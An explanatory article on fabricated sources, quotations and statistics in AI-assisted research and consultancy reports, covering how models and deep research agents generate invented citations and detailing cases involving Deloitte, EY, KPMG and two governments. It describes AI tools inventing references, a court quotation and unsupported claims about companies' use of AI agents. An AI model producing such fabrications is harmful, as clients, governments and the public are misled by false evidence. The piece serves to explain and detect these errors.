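# Fabricated sources and statistics in AI-generated research and consultancy reports

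## What counts as a fabricated source, and how does an AI system write a cited report?

A fabricated source is a book, study, court ruling, web page or other document that a text cites but that does not exist. Quotations, figures and events can also be fabricated, meaning that they are made up but presented as fact. Since 2025, governments, all of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and other consultancies have published reports containing such fabrications, often after using artificial intelligence (AI) to research or write the reports.

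An AI system fabricates when it presents a source, quotation, figure or event that it never found and that does not exist or has no basis. This requires no intent to deceive. Researchers usually call it hallucination, but they differ on what the term covers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if some detail in it is verifiably false. A reference that merely lacks an author or a venue does not count if the rest is correct and a reader can still identify the work.

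### The classes of error

The table sorts the errors in such reports. Its examples are all made up and concern pipe organ repair in Belgium. In them, P. Claes's article "Tuning Church Organs" (2016) represents a real publication.

| Error | Invented example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent reference | "L. Maes, *The Economics of Organ Repair*, 2021", a book nobody wrote | Look it up |
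| Altered reference | "P. Claes and J. Wouters, Tuning Church Organs, 2019" | Look it up and compare every detail |
| Unsupported citation | "Repair costs doubled after 2010 (Claes 2016)", though the article never discusses costs | Read the source |
| Invented quotation | "We are losing our last craftsmen" (Claes 2016), a sentence the article does not contain | Read the source |
| Invented figure | "The market reached €42.7 million in 2024", a number nobody published | Read the cited source; if the report cites none, search for the number's origin |
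| Invented case study | "A Ghent workshop cut repair times by 30% with 3D scanning", though no workshop did | Read the cited source, or ask the firm |
| Invented link | An address on a trade association's real website that does not open and has no archived copy | Open it, then search a web archive |
| Stale link | An address that opened in 2022 and no longer does, but has an archived copy | Open it, then search a web archive |

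A stale link, which once led to a real page, is not a fabrication. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) spotted stale links by searching for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). The archive has gaps, so a real page that nobody saved can be mistaken for an invented one.

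Looking up a reference works only if the checker compares every part of it. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 hallucinated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were entirely invented, and another 27 mixed real and false parts. Some carried a genuine identifier (the number that leads to a paper online) that belonged to a different paper. A reader who checks only that the identifier leads to a real article will accept such a reference. Ansari classified the references alone, and a detection company had already flagged them, so the proportions may not hold for consultancy reports. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference-checking software, treats a wrong venue, a wrong year and a misassigned identifier as separate faults, all hard to spot because the reference looks complete.

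A catalogue search won't expose an unsupported citation, because the source exists and every detail matches. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that nothing in the AI system's search results supports from claims supported by a retrieved document other than the one cited. An editor can fix the second kind by changing the citation, but has to remove the first.

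### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

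P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token fits what precedes it. No factor measures whether the finished reference matches anything in a library.

An AI system asked for a source on Belgian organ repair will likely start with a Flemish surname. It then adds a recent year, a title containing "restoration" or "heritage", a journal that publishes such articles, and a volume number in the right range. Each part is reasonable given the parts before it, but a source matching all of them may never have existed. Ansari compares the process to a phone's autocomplete, and adds that after one wrong token, later ones tend to stay consistent with the mistake.

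The same process also produces correct references. This happens when the training text repeated a reference so often that the correct continuation is more likely than the alternatives, which favours famous works. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research in which 90% of the valid references that models produced were to papers in the most-cited tenth. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes interference, in which a model mixes up details of similar papers. The model in that experiment had to fill in a fixed format that left no room for "I don't know", which itself encourages plausible inventions. Models are probably less reliable on small industries, because little is written about them and few people cite it.

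For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. More than half of the answers named papers that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Among the 7,581 answers that named a real paper with a working identifier, 97.1% gave the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% gave the right list of authors. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the others. A likely reason, which the experiment did not test, is that other papers cite a study as "Smith et al.", so the training text repeats the first author's name far more often than the rest.

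Models also get identifiers wrong, perhaps because a title gives no clue to the digits. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Fifty of the passages had originally been published with a fabricated reference, but the models hardly ever reproduced it and made up a new one instead. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details.

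### Chatbots, search-augmented models and deep research agents

A chatbot without search can draw only on its training and whatever the user pastes in. Any reference the user didn't supply comes from memory.

A search-augmented model runs one or a few web searches before it answers. In the simplest form that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has documented, the model passes the user's question to a search tool and answers from the top results, with no planning. In one of OpenAI's current setups for developers, the model may or may not search, depending on the question. An answer from a product with web search may therefore still come from the model's memory. Rao and colleagues found that between 3% and 13% of the links from the search-equipped systems they compared were invented.

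A deep research agent plans, searches and reads repeatedly, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes models that can draw on hundreds of sources and work for tens of minutes, and it lists market analysis among their uses. Each request that a model sends to outside software, such as a search engine or a page reader, is a tool call. An agent often consults more pages than it cites, so the report shows only part of what the agent read.

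### One figure's path through a deep research agent

Agents differ in design but share most of their parts. The system in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) has an orchestrator that sets tasks, readers that pull passages out of documents, an aggregator that merges the passages into short reports, and a writer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source systems of this type and compares the way information passes between the parts to a game of telephone.

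Suppose a consultant asks such an agent for the size of the Belgian organ-repair market, and the only document with an answer is a trade association's annual report, in Dutch, which puts combined sales of repairs and new organs at €14 million for 2022. A sound report would give that figure with its year and scope, and name the association.

The agent first writes a plan that splits the request into smaller questions and often includes an outline. The outline may include a heading for "market size in 2025 and growth to 2030", but nobody has published those figures, so the report has nothing to put under it. The orchestrator in MS-Agent, one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, writes its plan before any search has shown what exists. A plan can also drop a condition of the request, which Zhan and colleagues call restriction neglect. Here the plan might replace "repair" with "organs"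 without flagging the change.

The system then writes search queries. An English search for "Belgium pipe organ repair market size 2025" may never find an annual report written in Dutch. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists vague queries and near-identical repeats of a failed query among the recurring faults. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its agents tended instead to write long, specific queries that returned little. Early versions also chose pages built to rank high in search engines over authoritative documents further down the results. Anthropic's engineers changed the agents' instructions to counter both problems.

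A search returns titles, addresses and a few lines from each page. An agent can take a number from those lines without opening the page, and so miss that the €14 million includes new organs. If it tries to open the annual report, the site may block automated readers, the page may no longer exist, or the content may be in a form the reading tool cannot handle. Yu and colleagues also saw agents retrieve the right evidence but not use it.

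The agent turns what it has read into notes. "Repairs and new organs, €14 million, 2022" can shrink to "a market of about €14 million", and the name of the association can drop out. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes passages that software copies out of a document, which keep a record of their source, from rewritten summaries, which carry none. Summarising several documents together adds risk. In MS-Agent, where the searcher summarised one page at a time, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in under 1% of the sentences they sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where the searcher summarised all the results of a query together, they found mistakes in 62%. The two systems run different models, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap.

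The agent then checks what is missing and searches again. It can correct earlier errors at this stage, and Yu and colleagues report that agents often recover from failed tool calls. But an agent may also stop too soon or reach the limit on how much text its model can take in at once. Anthropic's system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how the agent Tongyi DeepResearch periodically compresses its history into a summary and continues from that. If the summary leaves out the scope of the €14 million, later steps work without it. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents use more of what they retrieve early than of what they retrieve later, and that they occasionally base a new search on a claim they made up.

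A model starts writing with notes, an outline and headings such as "Market size". If the market figure has been lost by then, the model can complete the sentence "The market is worth" by the same process that completes a reference from memory. Yu and colleagues observed models filling gaps this way mostly where a report had to satisfy a demanding structure. In TrajectoryKit, a system that runs on a small model, Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly found the orchestrator attaching a precise, invented statistic to a source that does not state it.

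An AI system may add citations last. Anthropic gives the draft and the documents to a separate agent to find where citations belong. A correct number may then get the wrong citation. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that retrieval software matches topics, so a page about Belgian organ repair ranks high whether or not it contains the figure. The web address can also fail. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents blend the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a new one, but they could not look inside the commercial products to check. Some systems add a reviewer that criticises the draft. Rasheed and colleagues point out that it often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it tests whether the text is consistent and misses earlier errors.

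### Which method produced the published reports?

In most published cases, nobody outside the organisation knows whether the writers used a chatbot, a search-augmented model or a deep research agent. A citation to an invented book looks the same whichever tool produced it. Ansari groups the NeurIPS references with a US government report and the consultancy work for which Deloitte refunded money in Australia, and says the common factor is the use of language models without adequate checking. That could equally have happened with any of the three tools.

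Even researchers who run the agents see only part of the process, and a reader who has only the finished PDF sees none of it. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the steps of commercial agents from what the web pages displayed, and the page for Grok, xAI's model, did not show the planning.

The published cases and the experiments on agents are therefore separate kinds of evidence. A case can establish that an invented book reached a client, but not how often agents invent books. Researchers can measure how often an agent invents links under test conditions, but that rate doesn't show whether an agent wrote a particular footnote in a consultancy report.

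## What went wrong in Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government?

In 2025 Deloitte Australia reviewed a welfare penalty system for the federal government. Its report cited books that do not exist and quoted words that a judge never wrote. Two government departments have since released their correspondence with the firm under freedom-of-information law. Deloitte's letters describe which AI tools it used and for which tasks, which answers some of the questions that the report alone leaves open. The letters are also hard to reconcile with parts of what Deloitte and its critics said at the time.

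### What the government commissioned

People in Australia who receive unemployment payments usually have to look for work and attend appointments. Since July 2018, a largely automated IT system has penalised those who miss an obligation, under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Penalties begin with demerit points and suspended payments and can end with the loss of income support. In late 2024, the rules applied to about 641,000 people each month.

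The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to find out whether the system followed the law. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), the department already knew of defects, some dating from 2018, that had wrongly penalised 1,326 people. It had also decided in September 2024 to stop one kind of cancellation, but the system still cancelled another 45 people's payments after that. Deloitte was to compare the computer code with legislation and policy, and deliver a Statement of Assurance with its main findings and a Final Report with the full analysis and recommendations. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the job cost about A$440,000.

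Under an earlier scheme, Robodebt, welfare software had departed from the law by calculating debts from averaged tax-office data. In November 2019 the Federal Court made orders, agreed between the parties, affirming that such data alone did not establish that Deanna Amato owed money. Deloitte's main test in the new review was traceability, meaning a documented link from each rule in the software to an Act or a government policy. To follow such a link, a reader needed correct section numbers, case citations and quotations.

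### How the errors came to light

The first warning came on 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the Final Report, when a department official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" in the footnotes. The list included three links that led to "page not found" errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the email with other papers. A dead link is a reason to check whether the source exists, although the link may only be out of date. The official raised the links only as a matter of formatting.

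Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in the report. On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review*, a business newspaper, asked the department about four suspect references. The department asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. At 4.24 pm Deloitte sent a draft press statement claiming that the content of each cited article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". A senior official declined to approve it. That evening Deloitte sent corrected references and assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list.

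On 27 August, five days after the assurance, the newspaper asked about a quotation in the report's account of the Amato case that appeared in no court document. The department demanded a full check of every reference and a "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be right.

On 2 September Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance, which was considering whether the matter counted as a significant event under the firm's government contract. Deloitte blamed AI for the citation errors and said the employment department already knew the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, objected in a reply dated 8 September, which is in a second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had "at no point" told the department that AI was responsible.

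Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 including tax, a little over a fifth of the reported fee. She said that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Tadros and Karp reported in October that Deloitte had agreed to repay the instalment, though the department would not tell them the amount. Neither their article nor the released letters record the repayment.

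Deloitte delivered revised versions of both documents on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put the new Final Report online on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country. Its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list.

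On 14 October the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the head of the department. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) she accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, however, the firm had told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy and had missed some of the errors.

The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections". Its notice does not list the corrections, so the public record does not show whether they concerned sources, legal statements or typing errors.

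### The false references and the invented quotation

The first Final Report attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who confirmed that neither exists. Six footnotes cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly about Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, and a seventh cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*. The footnotes gave page numbers, such as 47–9 and 122–5.

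The first version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), from June, had already listed the Centrelink book as an example of the academic literature that the reviewers had examined.

The report cited two more nonexistent works under the names of real scholars. One was a 2012 article on social security attributed to Carolyn Adams. The other was a case study of software planning attributed to Björn Regnell, a professor at Lund University in Sweden.

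Other references got details of real sources wrong. The report cited an article by Terry Carney, a scholar of welfare law, with the right journal, year, volume and issue but the wrong title. It also cited a speech of 15 September 2014 by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". Department officials found that Justice Perry and Dr Natalie Cujes were two different people. The revised report attributes the speech to Justice Melissa Perry, keeps the date, changes the title and gives the venue as a conference in Cambridge.

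Officials checked both documents footnote by footnote and marked more than 40 entries in the Final Report for review. Many faults were small, such as a wrong year or the wrong Senate committee. But the officials also could not find about ten works that the newspaper had not asked about. Some of these were policy briefs and factsheets that may once have been online, so the failure to find them does not prove they were invented.

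The check itself was fallible. The Statement of Assurance listed another Carney article as published in the *Monash University Law Review*, and an official marked the entry "Accurate". The Final Report cited the article as published in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*, and Deloitte used that citation when it revised the Statement.

Both documents also cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which do not exist. In three places, the citation given for the Amato case belonged to an unrelated migration case. The report misspelled the name of the judge, Jennifer Davies, and attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders, which have no such paragraphs. The first sentence began, "The burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence".

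That quotation changed the legal point as well as the wording, presenting a general rule about who must prove a debt. In the genuine passage, which Deloitte quotes in the revised report, the court stated that the decision-maker had no material capable of supporting the conclusion that Amato owed the debt. Anyone relying on the first version would have attributed a broader principle to the court than it had stated.

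### Which AI tool produced them?

The methodology section of the revised report discloses one use of generative AI. Deloitte's technical team, with the department's prior agreement, used a "tool chain" (a set of linked programs) built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help assess whether the system's code could be matched to its written requirements. The department licensed the tool chain and hosted it in its own space on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

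When the disclosure appeared, Rudge told Tadros and Karp that Deloitte had "issued a confession" and that AI had performed a core analytical task. The released letters contain no statement that the same tool invented the references, though that was a natural assumption.

According to the letter published by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte's staff used different tools shortly before delivering the documents: ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They pasted in a summary of the Amato case and asked for a shorter one. They also pasted in a list of sources and the draft citations, and told the tools to complete them according to a style guide. Deloitte wrote that its investigation had "confirmed" that the AI tools produced inaccurate output, which led to errors in the footnotes and reference list.

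The firm's letter ties AI to the false references, but through citation tools that neither the methodology section nor the update note of the revised report mentions. The report discloses only the AI that analysed code. An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review blamed human error and drew no conclusion about AI. The letter is better evidence because the firm sent it to the government as a formal account. Both accounts can be partly true, since a person had to miss the references that the software invented.

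Deloitte's account explains some errors better than others. A model asked to "complete" a citation must supply whatever is missing, and the models that Topaz and colleagues tested often failed at a similar task. The wrong title for the Carney article fits this explanation well. The Amato quotation could have come from the request for a shorter summary, though the released letters do not include the text that staff pasted in.

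The Centrelink book is harder to explain. Deloitte replaced it with a chapter by Crawford and two colleagues that has the same publisher and year, so a model might have invented the book from the chapter's details. But the chapter starts on page 232, and the false citations gave pages between 45 and 125. Either the model also invented the page numbers, or it didn't draw on the chapter.

Two web addresses in the first version also end with the site's name repeated and joined to "+10" or "+2". These endings look like the source labels that a chatbot with web search attaches to its answers, copied along with the text. If so, someone used such a chatbot to find sources or fill in missing details. The released files don't include the original source list, the prompts or the chatbot's answers, which are the only records that could settle the question.

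### Were the replacements the original sources?

On 22 August, Deloitte sent replacement references that it called "corrected". This implies that Deloitte had used real sources but described them wrongly. If so, the August list should match the revised documents. The table compares them at five places.

| First version | Deloitte's correction of 22 August | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Final Report, p. 52: Crawford's nonexistent book on Centrelink | A 2021 chapter by Crawford and two colleagues | That chapter and four other works |
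| Final Report, p. 53: Crawford's nonexistent book on administrative discretion | A 2020 book that Crawford co-edited | A chapter from that book and three other works |
| Final Report, p. 12: Adams's nonexistent 2012 article | A 2014 article by Adams and a 2008 article by two other scholars | Adams's 2014 article and five other works, without the 2008 article |
| Final Report, p. 26: Carney's 2024 article under a wrong title | The same article with its real title | Six other works, without the 2024 article |
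| Statement of Assurance, footnote 2: the Centrelink book and an article by Carney | None listed | The Carney article and eight other works |

Deloitte could have fixed the citation of the Carney article on page 26 by correcting its title, since the real title was known. The revised report instead cites six other works there. The reviewers may have decided that the article did not support the text.

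Adams's 2014 article is also unlikely to be the source Deloitte originally meant to cite, because it examines how the office of Australia's information commissioner is organised, whereas the nonexistent article was supposed to draw lessons from social security. In August Deloitte introduced this replacement with "Cf", which lawyers use to signal a comparison or contrast. The revised report simply lists it among examples supporting a sentence about flexibility and fairness in regulation.

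The longer new footnotes do not by themselves prove that a claim never had a source. Most begin with "See, eg", which introduces examples, and the review's method included a study of academic literature, so the team may have read widely and kept poor records. But a garbled reference needs only one correction, and Deloitte looked for additional sources.

Some sources added in the revisions postdate the work. Deloitte states that the Final Report rests on work completed by 4 July 2025, but the revised text cites a government web page dated 2 September. The September edition of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) rests on work completed by 18 June but cites figures running to July. Agencies update such pages, and the first edition of the Statement cited an earlier version of those figures, but the revised footnotes still cannot serve as a record of what Deloitte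 consulted.

Deloitte also broadened its disclaimer. In June it had declined to vouch for information supplied by the department. In September it added the academic and other literature, saying it had "not attempted to verify these sources independently" unless noted. The firm may have meant that it did not test the scholars' conclusions, but the addition is still strange, because Deloitte told the department it had comprehensively reviewed the citations.

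The revised report still had citation errors. A copy dated 26 September gives 2001 as the publication year of a paper from a 2021 conference. Another footnote, attached to a sentence about a public statement by the department's secretary, lists academic works on regulation and automation but not the statement itself. Those works may be real, but the footnote does not support the sentence.

### Do the findings survive?

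Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. A department spokesman agreed, saying that "the substance of the independent review is retained". But Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed, undisclosed and non-expert method.

Deloitte's main finding did not depend on the false references. It concluded from departmental records, interviews and the code that it could not give assurance that the system operated in line with the law. Its technical team tested 368 business rules, the instructions that decide what happens to a jobseeker. It judged that 83 were fully met, 192 partly met and 62 not met, and found no evidence either way for 31. The conclusion also had outside support. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* noted that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints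 about government agencies, had found cancellations under the framework unlawful.

The documents do not fully support Rudge's claim that "the core analysis was done by an AI". The methodology section also lists manual review of the code and interviews with IT specialists, and describes the AI tool as part of one task. But that task was tracing code to requirements, which was close to the review's main purpose. The section omits how much of the tracing the model did and how often staff found it wrong. Deloitte warns that the mapping of rules involved subjective judgement. The firm or the department holds the interviews and many of the records, so an outsider cannot repeat the work.

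False references did more damage in the passages that explain why traceability matters and what a fair penalty system should look like. Many of the claims there are uncontroversial, and other literature can support them. The first version also cited real sources for some, including a High Court judgment. But the false references can't show that Deloitte reached these claims by reading the literature.

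The recommendations also varied in how well they were supported. Deloitte advised the department to keep a register linking each rule to the law, which follows from its finding that no such register existed. It also advised building the software from flexible modules, and the first version cited Carney's mistitled article in support. According to the newspaper's query, the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that modular software would leave more room for human judgement. That argument is reasonable, but it is Deloitte's own, and correcting the article's title could not make the article support it.

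One of the report's most consequential conclusions has a weakness that a search for false references would not reveal. Deloitte wrote that the system's detected error rate was below 0.01%, far lower than that of people processing data by hand, and that this did not justify suspending the whole framework. But the 1,326 people known to have been affected equal about 0.2% of one month's caseload. The rate falls below 0.01% only if five years of monthly caseloads are added together, counting the same people again each month. The rate also excludes undetected errors, although Deloitte argues elsewhere in the report that more defects probably exist. For the human error rate, Deloitte relied on research into spreadsheet mistakes, a reference that an official checked and marked "Accurate".

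## Which other reports contained invented sources?

On 22 November 2025, seven weeks after the Australian government published Deloitte's corrected welfare report, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, reported that another Deloitte report cited research papers that do not exist. Over the following year, EY, KPMG and the South African government withdrew documents because of similar findings, and PwC and Accenture promised corrections. Headlines often did not distinguish between nonexistent references, altered references and unsupported citations.

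### Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian report was a plan to relieve Newfoundland and Labrador's shortage of nurses and doctors. The province paid just under C$1.6 million for it in eight instalments, according to Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025). The plan forecast the workforce in 21 health occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

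The Independent, a local news site, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four citations in the 526-page report were to papers that do not, or appear not to, exist. Its reporter contacted two of the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, was listed as co-author of a paper on the cost-effectiveness of a programme to keep nurses in rural areas. She said that her team had studied rural nursing but had never analysed cost-effectiveness or had the financial data to do so. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a health workforce researcher, said that a paper on local recruitment listed under her name did not exist, and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

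Deloitte linked another citation, for a paper on respiratory therapists' workload during the pandemic, to an unrelated article on a real journal's website. The society that owns the journal confirmed that it had never published the paper (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*).

Deloitte cited the respiratory therapists' paper for the claim that the pandemic increased their workload and stress, which few people would dispute. It cited the two papers on cost-effectiveness for the claims that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones, and that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy. These two papers mattered more because a government could rely on both claims when deciding how much to spend on bonuses.

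Deloitte Canada replied in an unsigned statement that AI had not written the report and that staff had used it only "to support a small number of research citations". That could mean that staff asked an AI tool to tidy up references to papers they had read, which is roughly how Deloitte's Australian firm explained its own errors. It could also mean that they wrote a sentence first and then asked the tool for a source to support it. MacLeod's answer makes the first explanation harder to accept, because her team had no such study to cite, although the tool could have attached her name to somebody else's study.

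Deloitte promised "a small number of citation corrections" and stood by its recommendations. It did not answer a question about a refund. The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* reported that the health department had asked Deloitte to review the entire document. A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator that using AI to supply citations was backwards, since the literature review should come before the conclusions. The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* reported that the regulator had opened an investigation. The regulator can caution the firm, refer the complaint to a disciplinary panel, or restrict or suspend the firm's licence.

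Fabricated sources had already come to light that autumn in the province's Education Accord, a policy report. Tony Wakeham, who was about to become premier, called the errors embarrassing and promised to ask the report's writers what was factual. The Independent inferred from the errors that AI was the likely cause. After the Deloitte story, Wakeham's office asked officials to develop guidelines to prevent a repeat.

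### Documents that governments published themselves

In May 2025 journalists found nonexistent studies among the references of the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. According to Scroll.in, the *Washington Post* also found that some of the web addresses contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to its sources. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", which might explain the tags but not the nonexistent studies. A corrected version went online a few hours later.

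The tag is better evidence of AI use than the text's style, because people do not type it by accident. But it shows only which tool supplied a particular link, so someone could have used ChatGPT to find references for a text that people had written.

South Africa's draft national AI policy had 67 academic citations, at least six of them fabricated, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The news site News24 was the first to notice the fabrications. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April 2026, calling the false footnotes an "unacceptable lapse" that proved the need for human oversight of AI use. ITWeb Brainstorm reported that two officials had been suspended and that Malatsi had appointed a panel, led by the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, to oversee a new version.

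### EY Canada's study of loyalty fraud

The large consultancies also publish reports that no client ordered, usually to attract business. These reports have no contract to enforce and no correspondence with government for journalists to request, so outsiders have to infer what happened from the published text and the firm's statement.

EY Canada's *Points of Attack* (2025) was a 44-page study of fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. International Accounting Bulletin reported that consultants used it to promote the firm's cybersecurity services. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, published its findings about the study on 14 May 2026. EY Canada had removed the study from its website by 19 May, when Consulting.ca published *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026).

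Most coverage reported that 16 of 27 references were false, but news outlets disagreed about what "false" meant. Raconteur wrote that the 16 sources did not exist and that four more might not exist online. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* counted misattributed sources among the 16.

The examples in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero's series of such investigations, suggest that the count mixes several kinds of error. One is a "Loyalty Economics Report" by the consultancy McKinsey that does not exist. Another is a link to a real page on the technology site TechCrunch that only lists its articles about loyalty programmes. Four of the eight examples have addresses that return a "not found" error. GPTZero concedes that the publisher may have removed one of those articles, and it does not mention looking for archived copies, so some of the 16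 may be dead links to real articles. But the company also found that more than half of the titles in EY's list match no real source, so a stricter count would probably still be high.

A blog post on the site Financial IT cited the McKinsey report under the same name six months before EY did, so EY's writers or their software probably copied this false reference from the web rather than inventing it.

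The study also gave contradictory values for loyalty points. On page 4, EY valued all the world's points at $200 billion and wrote that 30–50% of them go unused. On page 10, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If both the unused share and the page 10 figure were right, all points together would be worth between $400 billion and about $667 billion.

Another figure came from a real source, but EY misstated the period it covered. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, had reported that loyalty fraud rose 89% from 2018 to 2019. EY gave those dates on page 11, but on page 6 it presented the 89% as the increase since 2019.

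### KPMG's "Total Experience"

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report summarises an annual global study of customer service. Its country chapters describe companies that supposedly use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. All 45 of the report's citations belong to these case studies.

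City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that only five citations pointed accurately to real sources and that 40 of the 45 titles were "fake". The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, on which the coverage relied, identifies a likely real source for 28 of those 40, so it does not show that KPMG cited 40 sources that do not exist. One typical entry is titled "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys" and lists the bank BNP Paribas as its author. The article behind it is "BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice", published on another organisation's website.

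These 28 are altered references. The other 12 are so vague that nobody can tell which page KPMG meant, such as an entry for an online shop that gives only the shop's name, the phrase "AI-enhanced Retail Logistics" and a year. These 12 may or may not refer to something real. GPTZero did not show that any of the 45 sources is nonexistent.

The company separately judged whether the sources it had identified supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two sets of ratings gives the following counts.

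| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Number | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unable to determine | 12 | not rated | not rated | not rated |

The accuracy of a reference was a poor guide to the accuracy of the claim beside it. Six of the 16 "hallucinated" references led to a source that fully supported KPMG's text, but only one of the five good references did. The sample is small and some of the ratings are debatable. For instance, GPTZero rated a source on Mercedes-Benz as partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, which is irrelevant to whether it supports the claim.

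The unsupported claims did more harm than the wrong titles. KPMG wrote that the bank UBS uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. UBS told the *Financial Times* that this was "factually incorrect", according to International Accounting Bulletin. KPMG had cited a real article about UBS under its correct title, so a reader who checked only that the article existed would have missed the unsupported claim.

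Three other organisations also objected. Swiss Federal Railways said KPMG's account of journey-planning agents was "not accurate". Transport for London called a passage about agents that manage congestion "misleading". KPMG also said the health service in Greater Manchester had agents that triage patients, predict readmissions and automate referrals. A spokesperson for the service said this did not really match the press release KPMG seemed to have based it on. The closest match GPTZero could find was a press release about diagnosing lung cancer.

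Many of the errors present ordinary projects as examples of AI agents. The "agents" in an article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human staff. For claims about AI agents at the railway company JR East, KPMG appears to have cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. A person might also exaggerate to promote a theme, but would be less likely to paraphrase nearly every title in a reference list.

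The altered references also hint at the kind of tool used. Many lead to company announcements from 2024 and 2025, which a model relying only on its training data would be unlikely to know about. Whoever or whatever compiled the list had probably found real pages and then described them wrongly.

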